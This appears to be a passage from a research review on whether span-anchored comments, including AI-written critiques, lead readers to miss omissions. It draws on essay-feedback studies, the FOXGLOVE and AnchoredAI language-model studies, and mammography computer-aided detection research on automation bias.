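Extra minor comments can still matter to whoever reads the critique. Suppose reviewers using either interface report four major problems, but those using the split screen also report six minor ones, while those commenting in the text report 16. Major problems then make up 40% of the split-screen comments but only 20% of the in-text comments, even though the in-text reviewers missed no more of them. If the comments don't indicate which problems are major, the reader of the in-text critique has to find those four among 20.

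This study only partly matches our question. The researchers called the two groups "high equivocal" and "low equivocal" problems, which suggests that they divided problems by how open to interpretation they were. A single ambiguous sentence could therefore fall into the first group. Also, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the formats were equal.

Hallman Martini's own study found a larger shift. Five tutors at a university writing centre commented on students' drafts, and the study analysed one response in each format from each tutor.

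| What the comment was about | End comments | In-text comments |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text, or more than two paragraphs | 45 (66%) | 23 (17%) |
| A paragraph, or more than one sentence | 11 (16%) | 19 (14%) |
| A sentence or less | 12 (18%) | 94 (69%) |

Here the in-text responses contained about half as many comments on the whole text and far more on sentences. One tutor, Scott, said that sentence errors distracted him so much when he commented in the text that he could not see the higher-order problems, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

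But the ten responses covered the work of nine students, so most drafts received comments in only one format. Hallman Martini also excluded responses that mixed the formats, although most of the tutors wanted to use both. Some tutors who had to comment in the text had added an email telling the student what to prioritise, and nearly all those who had to write an end comment had also marked the text. Excluding these responses made the formats easier to compare but probably exaggerated the difference between them.

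However, a much larger study found little difference between marginal and end comments. According to Hallman Martini, Dixon and Moxley (2013) analysed 118,611 instructor comments with software that searches for particular words, and found that both kinds were mainly about matters such as focus, evidence and organisation. Counting words is a crude way to classify comments, since "evidence" could refer to one quotation or the whole argument. Still, the study shows that teachers do write about higher-order concerns in the margin.

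I give the most weight to the 1998 result because it comes from an experiment on the interface itself. Commenting in the text probably encourages more small comments, but there is only weak evidence that it suppresses large ones.

### How tutors place an overall comment

*The Annotators' Perspective on Co-authoring with Structured Annotations* describes how five writing tutors reviewed a four-page essay, two on paper and three in Microsoft Word. They all went through it at least twice. On the first pass they marked grammar and similar problems. Afterward they commented on larger matters, such as the structure of the argument, at the end of the document or in an email.

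When a problem occurred throughout the essay, the commenters typically marked it where they first noticed it. One called a phrase an example of non-academic language and told the writer to look for more. The phrase was itself faulty, so it was not purely a stand-in for the wider problem, but the highlight showed only one of several places where the problem occurred.

The paper's remedy is to let a reviewer group separate comments under one heading. Eight graduate students tried this with 42 existing comments printed on strips of paper, and 82% of their groups collected comments on the same kind of problem, such as an inconsistent tone. Grouping suits dispersed errors because it keeps every location and shows that they share one underlying problem. The paper also summarises earlier research by Zheng and colleagues, which found that people reviewed grouped comments more efficiently and accurately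 than comments explained separately by email. Grouping doesn't help with an omission, because there are no locations to collect.

### Where does a missing counterclaim go?

*FOXGLOVE* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected sentence comments and overall comments on 69 argumentative essays by American high school seniors. Fourteen writing instructors took part, with two reviewing each essay. Four language models, all since replaced by newer ones, also reviewed each essay: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next 80B.

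Everyone followed the same procedure:

1. Write comments on particular sentences. Each comment concerns one goal and covers at least one full sentence.
2. Rank the three comments that are most urgent for improving the argument.
3. Write one overall comment on the essay.

The five possible goals were the writer's position, the claims supporting it, the evidence, a counterclaim (an objection to the position) and a rebuttal of that objection. For each essay, the researchers randomly chose three of the goals that it had not fully achieved according to earlier ratings.

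An invented miniature essay shows the difficulty:

```text
1. Schools should start later in the morning.
2. Teenagers would get more sleep.
3. My friend falls asleep in class every day.
4. More sleep would also improve grades.
5. For these reasons, schools should change their hours.
```

The essay leaves out every objection, such as the effect on parents who start work early. The guidelines required instructors to identify the relevant part of the essay for each goal, but gave no instructions for when that part was missing. An instructor could attach the comment to any of three stand-in spans: sentence 1, which states the position an objection would challenge; sentence 4, after which a counterclaim would fit; or the conclusion.

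The instructor could instead mention the missing counterclaim only in the overall comment. But that comment was meant to summarise how well the essay met its goals, and the urgency ranking did not include overall comments. A missing counterclaim could therefore rank among the three most urgent problems only if someone had first attached it to a sentence.

The rules for models were even stricter. Liu and colleagues rejected any response whose highlighted text did not match complete sentences in the essay, which ruled out empty spans.

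The one-goal rule can also split one gap into two comments. An essay with no counterclaim has nothing to rebut, so a reviewer might comment once on the missing counterclaim and again on the missing rebuttal.

### Agreement on spans, and on what matters

Instructors highlighted 42.8% of an essay on average. Qwen highlighted 46.2% and Llama 53.8%, but Claude highlighted 82.1% and GPT-5.2 88.3%. Claude and GPT-5.2 wrote more comments and attached them to longer passages. If none of its highlights overlapped, GPT-5.2 covered about 67 words per comment, compared with about 45 for instructors. Highlights that cover nearly the whole essay give a reader little guidance, much like a span that covers a whole answer.

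The researchers then compared pairs of comments on the same essay and goal. The table shows how often the two comments had at least one sentence in common.

| Goal | Between instructors | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Counterclaim | 36% | 66% |
| Rebuttal | 31% | 60% |
| Evidence | 21% | 27% |
| Claim | 17% | 27% |

Reviewers agreed most on counterclaims, which seems odd if a comment about a missing counterclaim has no natural place. One explanation is that many of the essays contained a weak counterclaim. An essay usually makes several claims, so two reviewers can easily criticise different ones, but it may contain only one short counterclaim. Reviewers may also share a habit of putting comments about missing counterclaims in a particular place, such as beside the conclusion.

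Liu and colleagues don't separate essays with a weak counterclaim from those with none. Their source collection labels the role of every sentence, so someone could make this comparison without collecting new comments. The comparison would show directly how consistently people choose a stand-in span when the counterclaim is missing.

Reviewers agreed much less about urgency. When two comments overlapped and both had a rank, the ranks matched 38.5% of the time and differed by 0.79 on average. Two people choosing ranks from 1 to 3 at random would match 33% of the time and differ by 0.89. Some of the disagreement may come from overlapping comments that address different flaws in the same sentence. Even so, reviewers showed little sign of agreeing on what a student should fix first.

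### Why FOXGLOVE cannot measure the effect of anchoring

Every reviewer in the study had to attach comments to sentences. To measure the effect of that rule, the researchers would have to compare two quantities:

effect = flaws reported with the rule − flaws reported without it.

FOXGLOVE provides only the first. For example, instructors wrote 81 comments about counterclaims. Without the rule, they might have written 50 or 120, and the dataset contains no evidence for either number.

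Each reviewer had to write exactly one overall comment per essay, so the number of these comments doesn't measure how often reviewers would choose to comment on the whole essay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their format may have drawn attention to the kinds of feedback that are easy to express in it.

Researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for code review by removing the counterclaim from half the essays and randomly assigning instructors to a feedback format.

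### Do models favour small corrections?

Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that is less favorable to language models. According to their summary, Mah and colleagues (2025) found that expert teachers gave feedback on several levels, while models defaulted to correcting sentences. Liu and colleagues also report the criticism that models can miss the most important issue in a draft, citing a group of studies that includes Mah and colleagues' and work on creative writing by Rashkin and colleagues (2025).

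In FOXGLOVE, instructors and models divided their comments among the five goals in almost the same way, which at first seems to contradict the claim about sentence corrections.

| Goal | Share of instructors' comments | Share of models' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 21.7% | 19.8% |
| Claim | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Evidence | 18.1% | 20.5% |
| Counterclaim | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Rebuttal | 5.7% | 6.1% |

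But the study's rules produced much of this similarity. Instructors and models received the same three goals for each essay, and the instructions forbade comments on grammar, punctuation, spelling and sentence structure. A model that would normally comment mostly on punctuation could not do so here.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Models may default to correcting sentences when the prompt leaves the choice to them, but still comment on the argument when told which parts to check. Similarly, in the earlier results for clinical notes, judges found omissions more often when they had a specific fact to look for. FOXGLOVE is good evidence that the models could discuss higher-order concerns, but it doesn't show what they would have chosen to discuss.

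The claim that models miss the main problem is harder to assess. In FOXGLOVE, the models ranked 78% of their counterclaim comments and 51% of their claim comments among the three most urgent. For instructors, the figures were 73% and 67%. So the models did not treat a weak or missing counterclaim as a minor detail. But there were three goals and three ranks, and the models wrote more comments about claims, so a model that ranked one comment per goal would produce a similar pattern.

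The instructors' disagreement about urgency also weakens the claim. If two trained instructors seldom agree on the most urgent flaw, a model that names a third flaw has not clearly missed anything. The claim is easiest to test on drafts with one dominant flaw, such as an essay that answers the wrong question.

Quality ratings don't settle the matter either. Two other instructors rated 105 comments on five essays without knowing who had written them. They rated the models' comments higher on everything except tone. Sentence comments by models averaged 3.80 out of 5 for specificity, and those by instructors averaged 1.96. Most of that gap came from length. The models wrote more than twice as many words per comment, and adjusting for length reduced the gap from 1.85 points to 0.45.

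None of the seven rating scales measured whether a review had missed something important. A reviewer could ignore the main problem and still get high marks for every comment. One scale measured whether the highlight was in the right place, which is unclear when the comment is about a missing counterclaim.

### Anchored comments against chat

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) did vary the format. In the study, 22 university students revised essays in Microsoft Word with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Each student used two interfaces, in random order. One showed the model's feedback as comments attached to the text, and the other showed it as chat messages.

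The students revised four essays of average quality from a US college admissions test, spending up to eight minutes on each. With each interface, they did one local task (grammar, word choice and style) and one global task (argument structure, paragraph flow and coherence).

In the anchored version, the model had to copy a span from the essay for every comment, and the software discarded any comment whose span it could not find. A comment about missing content was therefore kept only if it quoted something else in the essay, as with CriticGPT's rule against unquoted closing paragraphs.

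| Measure | Task | Anchored comments | Chat | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of document changed | Local | 6.8% | 22.5% | Yes |
| Share of document changed | Global | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Words per paste | Local | 35 | 199 | Yes |
| Words per paste | Global | 69 | 186 | Yes |

On local tasks, anchoring kept the changes small. With chat, students often pasted in a long rewritten passage, which changed sentences that had nothing wrong with them. One participant said, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

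On global tasks, the students still pasted much less text at a time from the anchored comments, but the share of the document they changed did not differ significantly. The paper says that the distinction disappeared, which is too strong because a study of 22 people could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that anchored comments confine people to small edits when the task calls for large ones.

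The amount of change is weak evidence of whether a global problem was solved. A student can rewrite a quarter of an essay without adding the missing counterclaim, or add it in two sentences. The paper concludes that revision quality was comparable, but the only related measure it reports is the students' rating of their own performance. The study also asked students whether the model had overlooked certain types of mistake, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

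The interfaces differed in the length and form of their feedback as well as in where comments appeared. Chat responses averaged 302 words and could include a complete rewrite. The anchored version gave about 14 or 15 comments per task, averaging 29 words each. Shorter suggestions might have led to smaller edits even in a chat window.

### More work, for a reason

Anchoring is supposed to save effort by showing people where to look. These students reported the opposite. On a standard workload questionnaire, they rated anchored comments as more demanding than chat:

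| Type of workload | Anchored comments | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80.7 | 51.8 |
| Physical demand | 50.7 | 25.5 |
| Effort | 73.0 | 41.4 |

Time pressure, frustration and self-rated performance did not differ significantly. The students filled in the questionnaire once per interface, after both tasks, so the results cannot show whether global revision was the harder part.

The extra work probably came from judging each suggestion, whereas with chat a student could accept a whole rewrite at once. Several participants said the anchored version made them think about whether they wanted each change and feel more in control of the result. Lou and colleagues consider the added effort useful for that reason. They may well be right, but without an independent measure of quality, the study can't show that the extra thought improved the essays.

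### Revising an essay and rating an answer

Some of the results are hard to transfer from revising to rating, because a rater only has to judge the text, not change it. Raters don't paste in rewritten passages, so the workload difference might disappear or reverse for them. The earlier finding that supporting quotes saved readers a little time is closer to a rater's situation. Feelings of ownership, which matter to writers, have no obvious counterpart in rating.

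An overall comment can be easier for a rater to use than for a student, because the rater doesn't have to work out how to repair the essay. The first-year students Hallman Martini surveyed mostly preferred in-text comments, and some complained that end comments were vague or hard to connect to particular passages. But two of the six students she interviewed said an end comment had led them to revise much more drastically, though one of the two was unsure whether the result was better. "This never considers an objection" may frustrate a student with a deadline, but a rater can check it by reading the essay once and then lower the score.

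The way students treat text without comments may carry over to raters. Sommers found that students avoided changing anything the teacher had not commented on, even when they sensed that it needed work. One of Hallman Martini's students, Penny, liked in-text comments because they pointed to what needed changing, and "if it doesn't need to be changed, there's nothing there." A missing counterclaim gets no in-text comment because there is no text to attach one to, so a rater who interprets comments as Penny does would accept the essay without it. Studies of mammogram readers have tested for this habit in people whose job is to judge.

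## Mammograms with computer marks: what readers miss elsewhere

In breast screening, a reader, usually a radiologist or specially trained radiographer, looks at X-ray images of both breasts and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious places in the images, and the reader then judges the whole case, including any unmarked areas. A rater who receives an answer with a span-anchored critique is in a similar position. The marks should help readers find cancers they would have overlooked, but the software also misses some cancers, and readers may assume that an unmarked area is clear.

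### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which CAD had made no significant difference to readers' average performance. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to study separately, so the researchers assembled 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9.

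Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the marks. They missed so many cancers that the researchers gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers to check whether the cases were simply hard. The table shows how often readers made the right decision, which was to call back women with cancer and not call back women without it.

| Type of case | Cases | With marks | Without marks |
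|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Six experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and based on their answers the researchers treated six cancers as undetectable. Without those six, the figures for cancers the computer had not marked still differed widely, at 33% when readers had the computer's marks and 54% when they did not.

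The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers without marks also called back more healthy women and did somewhat better on the correctly marked cancers, so they may just have been readier to call anyone back. If the 9-point difference on correctly marked cancers reflects that readiness, subtracting it leaves 16 points for cancers with no marks and only 4 for cancers with marks in the wrong places. This is a rough correction, but it suggests that the main harm came from images with no marks at all. (A reader who called a woman back because of a wrong mark also counted as correct, which makes wrong marks look less harmful.)

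Readers had reason to trust an unmarked image. In the earlier trial, a third of all cases were cancers, but only 8% to 25% of the unmarked cases were, depending on the set. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers this. The experiment therefore shows that readers rely on the absence of marks, but it exaggerates how often this would mislead them in practice.

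Another reader study found a smaller effect. Patient Care Online reports that radiologists identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without the software and 30.1% with it. The two rates were almost equal for marked cancers and for all cancers combined (63.2% and 62%), so the overall rates reflect little of the loss on unmarked cancers.

### Looking less or deciding differently

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or they may notice something suspicious and dismiss it because the software did not mark it.

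Eye-tracking work by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) supports the first explanation. In their visual search experiments, marks drew attention away from unmarked areas, and people did poorly on targets there. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes another experiment by Drew and colleagues, where people looked for a letter T among Ls. Wrong marks did more damage when targets were rare, as cancers are in screening. The second explanation has some support too. In an experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked the wrong place.

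The software in these studies is old, but modern AI can have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), 10 British screening readers judged the same 60 cases twice, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%.

The readers' eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second when they read these missed cancers with AI, and 0.47 times without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses the eye-tracking data to explain the missed cancers, but a 6% change looks too small to account for a detection rate that fell by almost half. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and decided not to call the women back, although the average rate does not show whether their eyes landed on the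 cancer.

As in the 2004 study, a general reluctance to call women back may account for part of the fall. When the AI wrongly marked healthy women, the readers made the right decision 39% of the time with AI and 21% without, so they made fewer unnecessary callbacks with AI even when its marks were false. Every reader also saw the cases without AI first, so it is hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. The scores beside the marks may have mattered as well. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case with three marks, which the AI had scored at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. Readers can apparently take a low score as reassurance about the place it marks, and raters might do the same with a comment graded "minor".

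### Studies with no harm or a net benefit

Readers can look at less of an image and still do better overall. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 radiologists on 150 cases, half of them cancers. With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent longer on the cancers. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is compatible with the losses that Taib and colleagues found, because the average combines the cancers that the AI marked with any it missed. A good tool marks most cancers, so gains on those can outweigh losses elsewhere.

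A large trial of the whole screening procedure is also reassuring. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two readers judge each case without AI. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. Interval cancers are found between screenings and include some that readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be chance, but the result makes a large net harm unlikely. Because the trial compared complete procedures, it cannot isolate the effect of the marks.

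Computer marks affected search differently on chest X-rays. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 images with and without boxes around suspected tumours. On correctly marked images, the boxes led the radiologists to search more of the lungs and take 4.9 seconds longer.

Twelve of the images contained a tumour but no box. One radiologist identified 8 of these tumours when working without boxes and 2 with them. The other two identified more with boxes, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. All three knew that the boxes had a sensitivity of 80%, so about one tumour in five would have no box. Twelve images are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but an average over readers could hide one who relies on the marks almost completely.

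Readers may also add nothing because there is hardly anything left to find. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors reviewed images from a swallowed camera. Boxes drawn by AI cut the share of lesions they missed from 13.6% to 1.16%, and the doctors reported no lesion that the AI had not already marked. But the AI left at most 18 of the 1,550 lesions unmarked, so this is little evidence of how hard the doctors looked. It is also unclear whether the contractors who seldom added to CriticGPT's pre-filled critiques didn't look hard or had little left to find, and in their case there is no reliable count of what remained.

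### Programmers who start from an automated review

An experiment on code review is closer to critiques of model answers than the mammogram studies are. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers recorded over 50 hours of 29 professional developers reviewing programs, with or without an automatically generated review to start from. Developers who had the automated review tended to concentrate on the places it indicated and did not search the rest of the code. They reported more low-severity issues than developers without it, but not more high-severity ones.

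So the marks changed where people looked, as they did in several of the X-ray studies. The result is less alarming than the mammogram figures, because the number of serious issues people found didn't fall, though it didn't rise either. Similarly, in the 1998 experiment on essay comments, commenting inside the text produced more minor remarks and about as many major ones.

### Reading first, and what it costs

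The obvious remedy is to judge the case before seeing the marks. Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer, and Kunar tested it on twenty students with no previous training in reading mammograms. They judged 1,000 images in each of two formats. In one, the marks appeared with the image, and in the other, the students gave a first answer, then saw the marks and gave a final one. Of the 100 images that contained a cancer, the software marked the cancer in 60, marked only somewhere else in 20, and marked nothing in 20.

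Reading the mammograms before seeing the computer's marks cut the share of missed cancers from 29% to 21%, without a significant increase in false alarms. But the students missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they read this way, 11% compared with 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

The gain is also less useful than it looks. It came from images with a mark in the wrong place, and the students did not improve significantly on images with no mark, where the readers in the 2004 study had done worst. The students only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where. A student who had missed the cancer could see a wrong mark, assume the software had found something, and change the answer to "present". Kunar considers this the likely explanation, since the second look took only about half a second on average. A rater could similarly lower a bad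 answer's score because of a mistaken comment, without noticing the real flaw.

Readers may also take a less careful first look if they know marks will follow. Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who expected marks later initially looked at less of the image than people who received none. Kunar's students did better when the marks came after a first look than when they came immediately, but the experiment had no group without marks, so it can't show whether expecting marks made them less careful.

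Telling people to read first does not seem to be enough. The readers in the 2004 study had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output, and they still did badly on unmarked cancers. In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the marks, and did so for only 34% of images. They raised fewer false alarms than students who always saw the marks (17% against 30%), but missed more cancers (32% against 26%).

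Developers could instead make the software mark more places so that it misses fewer cancers. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's team favours reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks, but warns against adding marks overall. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Missing fewer cancers would also make an unmarked image a stronger sign of health, so readers would have more reason to trust the lack of marks in the rare cases when the software has missed a cancer.

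### Flaws that have no place

A reader can still see an unmarked tumour by looking at the right part of the image, so these experiments apply most directly to local errors that a critique fails to mark. A missing step has no location where a rater could look, so we can learn little about omissions from the finding that marks redirect people's eyes. Marks may also reduce the detection of omissions less, because raters may already miss many of them. Physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages missed most omissions, and they also missed most factual errors.

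The habit of treating silence as reassurance could carry over more easily. How much reassurance a rater should take from an empty critique follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of a flaw after no comments = odds before × P(no comments | flaw) ÷ P(no comments | no flaw).

Suppose a critic leaves no comment on 20% of answers with a factual error and on 80% of answers without one. The ratio of these rates is 0.25, so if an answer had a 30% chance of containing a factual error, an empty critique lowers that chance to about 10%. Now suppose the answer also has a 30% chance of omitting a requirement, and the format does not let the critic report omissions. If omissions and factual errors occur independently, an empty critique is equally likely with or without an omission. The ratio is then 1, and the chance of an omission stays at 30%. A rater who applied the first ratio to both kinds of flaw would put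 the chance of an omission at about 10%.

None of these experiments tested whether raters make that mistake. A researcher could test it by deleting required content from half of a set of otherwise sound answers and randomly giving raters an empty critique or no critique. If raters with the empty critique accepted more of the incomplete answers, the empty critique would be misleading them. The researcher could then test a simple remedy, adding a note that the critique does not cover missing content. The note may not help much, since the radiologist followed the boxes despite knowing their error rate.
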